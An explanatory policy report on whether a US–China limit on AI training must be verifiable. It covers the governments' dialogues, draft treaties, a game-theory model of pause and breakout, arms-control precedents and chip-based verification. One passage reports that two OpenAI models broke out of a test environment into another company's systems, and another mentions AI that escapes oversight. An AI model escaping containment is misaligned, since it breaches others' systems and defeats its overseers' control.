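# Must a US–China limit on AI development be verifiable to be meaningful?

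## What limits on AI have been proposed or agreed between the US and China?

The United States and China are the two main centers of advanced artificial intelligence, and their companies compete to build the most capable systems. Since 2024, their governments have held occasional talks about the dangers. A limit on AI development would go further than talks by having both countries give up something they could otherwise build or do, either under a treaty or through matching promises. The agreements the two governments have announced are a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting accidents, and an understanding about military decisions, known mainly from one American official's account. None of these restricts how powerful a system either country may train. Researchers and campaigners outside government have proposed far stricter terms, in one case with exact numbers.

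### Training and compute

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, is a collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The developer trains the model rather than programming its behavior line by line. The developer feeds it text with the next fragment hidden, has it predict that fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over trillions of fragments. The developer then trains the model further on problems and tasks, rewarding successful attempts.

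All of this is arithmetic, which engineers count in single operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that the first stage takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments. For each weight and fragment, roughly two operations go to making the prediction and four to calculating the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion fragments of text takes about 10^24 operations. A single AI chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 63 years to do this, while a thousand such chips would need 23 days.

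Compute is the computing power that supplies these operations, and it comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers. Proposals for limits usually focus on compute because the chips are expensive physical objects that few firms can make, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Better methods and better data also improve AI, but a researcher can memorize a method and take it elsewhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base a draft treaty on this difference.

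Improvements in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed for some capability halves every year, then after three years a run of 10^24 operations achieves what took 8 × 10^24 at the start. A compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies, therefore permits increasingly capable models unless someone keeps lowering it.

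### What a state might promise

Five kinds of commitment come up in the US–China debate, and they ask for very different things:

- An incident notice. Each government tells the other when something has gone badly wrong with an AI system, for example when a model escapes its test environment and breaks into outside computers. Nobody builds less. Diplomats would class this as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side.
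- A pledge on use. A state may build what it likes but promises not to use it in a certain way. Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands is the standard case.
- A cap on training. Developers may not run training above a compute threshold. Smaller runs go on.
- A full pause. Developers stop all training that would advance the frontier, for a fixed term or until they meet some condition.
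- A ban on research. Scientists stop work on certain methods, even where the work needs little compute. Such a ban is meant to close the gap that algorithmic efficiency opens in a cap.

People often mean different things when they call such a limit "meaningful". For some, a limit is meaningful if it makes a state act differently than it otherwise would have. By that test, a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch means little unless the US or Chinese military had planned otherwise.

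Others want justified confidence, meaning good grounds for believing that the rival complies. Compliance alone may not provide it. China could fully honor a cap, but American officials might have no way of knowing and would then keep planning for the worst.

A limit also has to survive domestic politics, because an agreement that the next president drops or a legislature refuses to fund won't restrain anyone for long. Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence about compliance, most directly affects confidence. It may also help with the other tests, since a government that expects to be caught has a reason to comply, and a leader with evidence can defend a deal at home. But a limit can do well on one test and badly on another, and much of the disagreement over verification comes from treating them as a single test.

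### What the governments have agreed

The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covered how AI is used and included no provision for verifying compliance. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington. The paper attributes this mainly to staffing: generalist diplomats and White House aides had run the talks, and no institution with technical knowledge of frontier models, or authority over them, had a stake in continuing them.

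President Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announcing that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments. Asia Society pointed out that the US government at first issued no parallel statement. Neither side had promised anything except to talk, so the announcement contained nothing to verify.

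The US and China began talks on AI in New York on September 20, on the margins of trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence. On September 24, as Xi's state visit to Washington began, Trump played down any prospect of new rules. He said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

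The visit produced two short commitments. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese wordings, which are nearly identical, though the American text uses "super intelligence," or SI, Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses AI. The governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits," with another round due in November, and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

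The quoted commitments include no means of checking compliance. This hardly matters for a dialogue, but it matters more for the incident channel, because a government could break its promise by keeping quiet about an accident and the other might not find out. The published terms also do not define what counts as an incident. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

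Some people on the Chinese side evidently want firmer terms. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Under it, the two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then set rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. The last rule would make reporting obligatory rather than voluntary. Bessent described looser expectations in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he looked forward to exchanging "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

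Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, but his description left its scope unclear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions." A rule about any decision would cover even a drone picking its target or a missile-defense battery firing on its own, while a rule about major actions might cover only the start of a war.

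The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but the readout contains no military pledge. Trump told NBC that the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, and he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions verification. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work.

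It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and the leaders did discuss AI there, but their conversation was not a working session of officials. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should take up next, still described the round as set for November. No result from the round is on record. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

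China never agreed to the firmest restriction on compute between the two countries, the US controls on its access to advanced AI chips. The US Commerce Department tightened these controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms rent computing power.

### Proposals for real limits

Some outside proposals stay close to what the governments are already doing. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum modeled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude from the precedents that such talks last when they are held regularly, keep a narrow scope and give both sides something of value. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington,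 went a step further in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Besides an "AI red phone," it proposed that the two governments define a "genuine security threat" that would oblige them to slow development, and start a working group on how to do so. The governments adopted something like the phone but have not announced such a definition.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is at the other end of the scale. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. They want to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing AI. Their treaty would put every new training run into one of three bands. The last column converts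 the thresholds to chips, again assuming 5 × 10^14 operations a second per chip.

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden | More than 1,000 chips for 23 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring | Starts at 8 chips for about a month |
| Below 10^22 operations | Free | Anything smaller |

These numbers are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would forbid training either model again. Scher and colleagues defend the low cap as caution, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that a threshold set too high could do irreversible harm. They also concede that algorithmic progress will make models trained at the threshold more capable over time, perhaps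 much more. The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council. The treaty includes verification measures throughout, from locating existing chips to interviewing researchers. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay outside and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. Its authors acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. In 2025 they judged that it would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less workable and that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

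Two campaign groups want much the same outcome by other means. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, from 2024, proposes preventing anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. It would require licenses for large training runs and prohibit especially dangerous abilities, such as AI that improves other AI. PauseAI asks for a treaty that would halt the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can show that such systems are safe. Leading developers long ago surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

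Employees of AI companies have asked for less. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier." Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki both signed. The statement followed a week of alarm after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signatories were worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they did not ask any company to slow down.

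Both OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. Each company had briefly paused training on new models after security incidents that summer, but neither adopted a formal pause.

Bessent rejected a pause at a public event on September 8, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This did not address the letter's request, since the signatories had asked for the means to slow down later, not for a halt. It was also a prediction about China that nobody had yet tested in negotiation. The Center for American Progress saw cautious hope in his wording, because a refusal based on Chinese behavior might soften if that behavior changed. But "the Chinese won't pause" can mean that Beijing would never sign an agreement, in which case verification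 would not help. It can also mean that Beijing would sign and secretly continue, which is the fear verification is supposed to address.

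## Why might a limit need verification, and how much is enough?

The fear that a rival will sign a limit and secretly carry on has a standard form in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies it to a pause on frontier AI between two countries, a leader and a follower. Each can pause or advance, and Gan gives each outcome an illustrative value, the same for both countries:

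| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival keeps pausing | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

A country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing secretly is worth 3.2 and pausing is worth 2.5. If the rival advances, racing is worth 1.0 and pausing is worth 0.6. So both race and get 1.0 each, when a joint pause would have given them 2.5 each. The main argument for verification is that a promise to pause changes none of these payoffs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point about both countries. If American labs slow down while China continues, the United States loses its advantage. If China restrains its developers but believes that American labs are secretly advancing, it has a strong reason to defect.

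A state that breaks a promise loses some of its reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects this loss to be the main reason states comply with an agreement that nobody can enforce. But a good reputation helps in later dealings, so it matters less to a government that expects one successful breakout to settle the contest.

### Promises that need no checking

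The dilemma depends on the order of the four payoffs. In Gan's model, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries split the value of control equally if both advance or both pause, but a country that cheats successfully by advancing alone gets all of it. A catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control, with a probability of 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A breakout is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances alone, and a joint pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

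If a government puts the risk of catastrophe from its own breakout at 35% instead of 20%, the breakout is worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8, or about 2.45, and the government would rather stay in the pause as long as the rival does. It would still race if the rival raced, so it needs some confidence that the rival will stay in the pause too. Evidence that the rival is just as frightened of catastrophe could provide that confidence without anyone counting chips.

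Some commitments need even less verification. A government that let a machine launch nuclear weapons by mistake would bring disaster on itself, so it has reason to prevent this whatever its rival has promised. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that even the Cold War rivals shared an interest in preventing accidental nuclear escalation. Exchanging safety methods also needs little verification. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the new dialogue should remain a modest exchange of technical practices with no negotiated terms, which leaves little to cheat on.

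This may not extend far. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear launch is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. A cap on training would be a much larger concession than the nuclear pledge, because it would take away something both governments want.

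### How much detection deters cheating

In Gan's model, the two countries can pay for monitoring before a pause begins. If one country then cheats and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own program. Both are then racing, so the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q, or 3.2 − 2.2q. Complying is worth 2.5, so it is at least as good as cheating when q is at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. This threshold is low because a cheater gains only 0.7 over the joint pause if undetected and loses 1.5 if detected in time.

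"Timely" means within the response window, the time a state has to detect a breakout and act before the advantage is decisive. Gan assumes that discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be about 0.032, so even a weak monitor that makes one discovery every 31 months on average deters.

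However, a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The deterrence works on a government that has the values Gan assumes and estimates the odds correctly, but it gives little protection against one that wants control more or thinks it is too clever to be caught.

In this example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 units for every discovery per month, while a joint pause is worth only 1.5 units more than a race. Neither country would therefore accept more monitoring than 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 discoveries per month, which would initially give about a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time. Holding the cheater's chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 discoveries per month and use up 5.2 units, more than three times the gain from the pause. These two countries could therefore justify enough monitoring to deter each other, but not enough to be nearly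 certain of catching a breakout in time.

### Why the window shrinks

The 12-month window comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the follower starts six months behind. In Gan's version, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six.

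The same figure determines how long the leader can safely pause alone, since it would stay ahead for 12 months. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader alone pauses for those 12 months and continues safety research. A joint pause of the same length lowers the risk only slightly more, to 27%, but a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7%. These results assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from both programs. If the follower's program continues anyway, the risk is 94% with the lone pause and 79% with the 24-month joint pause.

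The longer a joint pause lasts, the faster a secret program can catch up, because both countries keep installing chips while neither's AI improves. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The follower would then need 12 months to catch up if it started a secret program at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the gap between the two countries has not changed.

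Deterring a breakout requires a monitoring rate m of at least 0.383 / w discoveries per month, where w is the window in months, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. The countries will pay for at most 0.056 discoveries per month, which means the window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on deterrence costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to finish. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement can start. If the leader needs one month to restart its program, cooperation holds only until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

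Chip growth drives this decline, so an agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would keep the window open, at least until better methods could substitute for more hardware. Closely matched rivals have less time from the start. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost.

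None of these dates is a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also only illustrative. Every discovery in the model is true and public, but in reality a false alarm could restart the race needlessly. The cost of monitoring covers resources but leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though in the simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first.

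The leader's threat to restart is also fragile. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the simulation, in which a race is far deadlier, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A more dangerous race therefore makes a pause more valuable, but it can also make the threat to restart less credible.

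### Biological weapons and the test ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no inspections, so it comes close to a test of a promise without verification. Satellites could not show what a laboratory was growing, and *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) recounts that East and West could not agree to let inspectors in. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty only required it to keep a commitment it had made on its own. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a huge biological weapons program.

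In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the cause remained in dispute until relations improved. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) lists the case among violations discovered through luck or informants rather than routine monitoring.

This is strong evidence that an unverified promise does not restrain a state that wants the weapon, but weaker evidence that inspections would have worked. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The convention still has no standing verification system, partly for that reason and partly because of disputes over trade secrets, biodefense and export controls.

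In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban, before they had agreed on inspections. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) records that the halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A promise without agreed verification can evidently give negotiators time, though in this case anyone with the right instruments could detect a large test in the atmosphere.

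Underground tests held up agreement because seismographs could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). American officials later considered eight to ten sufficient, and by February 1963 they had reduced their official demand to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but Khrushchev did not raise his offer. He told the British ambassador that inspections were a way to bring in spies, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

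The lack of inspections narrowed the 1963 limit on nuclear testing without making it worthless. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but allowed them underground. Each country could detect the banned tests from outside the others' territory. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere and routinely tested underground instead, so fallout decreased while the arms race continued.

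### Who decides what is enough

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, argued for accepting some risk of cheating because the United States would be in greater danger without a treaty. Conservative Republicans in the Senate had insisted on an ironclad verification system. The figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley observes that neither came from a technical expert.

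Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave the best-known answer in 1988, when he defended a treaty on medium-range missiles before the Senate. In his view, verification was "effective" if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This standard tolerates violations too small to matter militarily, and slow detection if there is still time to respond. It is very close to what Gan's response window measures.

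Nitze's standard requires a response as well as detection, and governments have often failed to respond effectively. Russia later broke the same missile treaty, after its inspections had ended. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* argues that a right to immediate inspection would have left Moscow little room to deny the violation. Instead, Russia drew out the dispute long enough to develop the missiles further and deploy them. Ifft thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification in general.

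Even a precise standard leaves room for argument. Nancy Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, traces the test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that assumptions about verification shaped American domestic politics in ways that hindered stable agreements. Daley draws on this history to argue that instruments and evidence narrow the range of reasonable answers but still leave more than one. For example, a country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated the remaining risk as disqualifying, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences for a state that was caught.

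Senators could disagree in the same way about Gan's figures. One could call a 32% chance of detection adequate because it makes cheating not worth the risk, while another could call relying on it reckless because an attempt to cheat would probably succeed.

### Would Beijing cheat?

Some American analysts think no realistic standard of verification would be enough. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, state that Beijing "intends to cheat." Their strongest argument is that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party could ensure that Chinese developers ignored it. They also argue that because China is behind, it would gain by slowing everyone else while speeding up its own development. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles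 and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

McGuire is almost as pessimistic, writing that any deal now would be "impossible to verify" and that China would be unlikely to keep it. He points to the 2024 Geneva talks, to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He also cites chip smuggling, the copying of American models and a poor Chinese record on arms control, though he names no specific breach.

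This record supports caution, but less directly than it seems to. The German and Soviet cases concern other governments. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the other powers knew about the German violations and lacked the will to act, so better detection would not have helped. Chip smuggling shows that Chinese buyers can evade American controls, but China never promised to respect those controls. The trade complaints bear more directly on whether Beijing keeps its word, though they involve very different commitments.

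Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China the technology and race ahead, whereas McGuire thinks tighter chip controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. With that lead, he thinks, Beijing would be more willing to negotiate and would comply for fear of being caught. His argument implies that verification could work under better conditions. Gan's model partly supports him, since a slower follower leaves a longer window, but it shows only a small effect from hardware controls. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the spread of ideas from the leader adds 2.9 months.

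One reply to the hawks is that Beijing has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. Wagman argues that neither government benefits from systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or help someone build a biological weapon. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. A government that believed a breakout could end in disaster would value it less, as in the 35% case above. But Carnegie also says the Chinese rules have not dramatically slowed innovation. The rules show that Beijing can supervise its developers, but not whether it would hold them back.

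China and the United States also doubt each other's compliance. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who favors engagement, says many Chinese security scholars are convinced that American talk about safety is a trap to slow China down. In News Times' *Will Trump and Xi Try to Slow the AI Arms Race* (2026), he says they see Trump's loosening of domestic AI rules as proof that Washington says one thing and does another. Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert quoted in *MAD problem*, says Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically stronger partner, partly because of China's 19th-century "unequal treaties".

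China also has a practical reason to worry about an American breakout. The US would start ahead, so China would have no lead to fall back on while it worked out what was happening. Gan tests a case in which 12 months of secret full-speed work by the leader is decisive. In that case, from the first months of the pause, the follower has less time to catch the leader cheating than the leader has to catch the follower, and cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

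## Can limits on AI training be checked?

A government that wants to check a limit on AI training must account for new chips as factories produce them, find out what declared chips are doing, and look for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight published proposals under these three tasks. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, and controls on new and declared chips to keep working even if an agreement covers quite small amounts of compute.

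### Counting chips like uranium

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms supply that memory. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory to the data center that installs it. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and probably for some years.

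Their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. This matters because China has its own chipmaker, SMIC, and Washington could not rely on Taiwanese records to learn what SMIC produces.

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are based on the resemblance between compute and nuclear material. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call compute the closest thing in AI to uranium, because inspectors can trace it and count it. But they also describe where the comparison fails. Inspectors can measure the physical difference between weapons-grade uranium and reactor fuel, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has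 answered customers' questions. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by calculating how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb, but nobody can predict AI progress that well.

Another difference is that a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did decades ago, while the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. And the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union verified limits on each other's arsenals directly, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

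### What declared chips have been doing

Since computation leaves no physical trace, an inspector needs the chips to keep one. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in its memory and logs a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that does not reveal them.
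2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, including the data, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a directory of owners, reads their logs, and asks the developer to show which recorded run produced each fingerprint.
4. The inspector reruns short stretches of that run on hardware both sides trust. Starting from one saved copy of the weights, the same data and code should lead to the next saved copy, apart from small rounding differences.
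5. If the record holds up, the inspector adds up its operations and compares the total with the limit.

Rerunning the recorded training is meant to catch a developer who submits an invented record of a smaller, permitted run. The sample of chips inspected can be small. If 10,000 of a million declared chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

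The scheme needs chips whose owners cannot alter the logging software, and training records that nobody can convincingly fake. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed both as unsolved research problems. They therefore look for redundancy. They outline six largely independent layers of verification for activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
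|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Log the chip's activity for confidential analysis | The other side may distrust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Measure power use, for example, and check that declared work accounts for it | The analysis poses unsolved technical problems |
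| Whistleblower programs | Give staff a safe way, and a reason, to report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Gather human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The whistleblower programs and interviews could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The chip features and attached devices could eventually make checks much more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around them until research advances substantially.

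A cheater needs only one gap in monitoring, so the chance of catching them is roughly the chance of detection at the weakest point. For example, even a perfect log of every declared chip would provide no information about an undeclared site.

Inspection also has to protect secrets, since the weights of a frontier model are worth stealing. The usual solution is a secured computer that takes in the sensitive material, runs an agreed test and releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Some current chips offer a version of this, called Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging evidence about cooperation between willing partners, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing.

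### Chips that enforce the rules

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts the chip's use. Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that leading chips already had much of the necessary technology, but that it would need to be made more secure. RAND, an American research institute, described two designs in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Under "offline licensing", a chip works only while it holds a valid license. "Fixed set" restricts networking so that a buyer can't combine chips into a large cluster.

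Ammann helped to develop a more ambitious version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which is still at the design stage. A secure processor would monitor data entering and leaving the AI chip and block any computation that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above a compute threshold. A secure enclosure would disable the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor would check the rules locally, without sending data to a regulator, and several parties would have to approve any change to them. This could prevent a violation rather than reveal it afterwards, which would help if there is little time to respond.

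Hardware-enabled mechanisms also raise the question of who else can control the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches. A treaty that relied on these mechanisms would require Beijing to accept functions much like those its regulator objected to.

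Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would publish the whole flexHEG design so that each side could examine it. But a published design does not prove that the factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues also list checking a finished chip against its plans as a problem. Devices attached from outside may be easier to accept, because both countries could vet them and neither would have to trust the chip's maker.

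### What exists in late 2026

The mechanism closest to becoming law only shows where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop smuggling to China, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes one method, in which trusted servers send a chip a signal and time its response. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar thinks exporters could introduce this method within about a year at fairly low cost, though it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research cautions that current chips cannot protect their identifying keys from a well-resourced attacker, who could use a stolen key to fake a location.

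The Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it.

Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that on November 18, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act, with a final text due in December. The version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including the timed signal and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should instead be random or come at very short notice. The bill covers only chips in foreign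 countries, so it could help Washington learn something about China's holdings but wouldn't help Beijing learn about America's.

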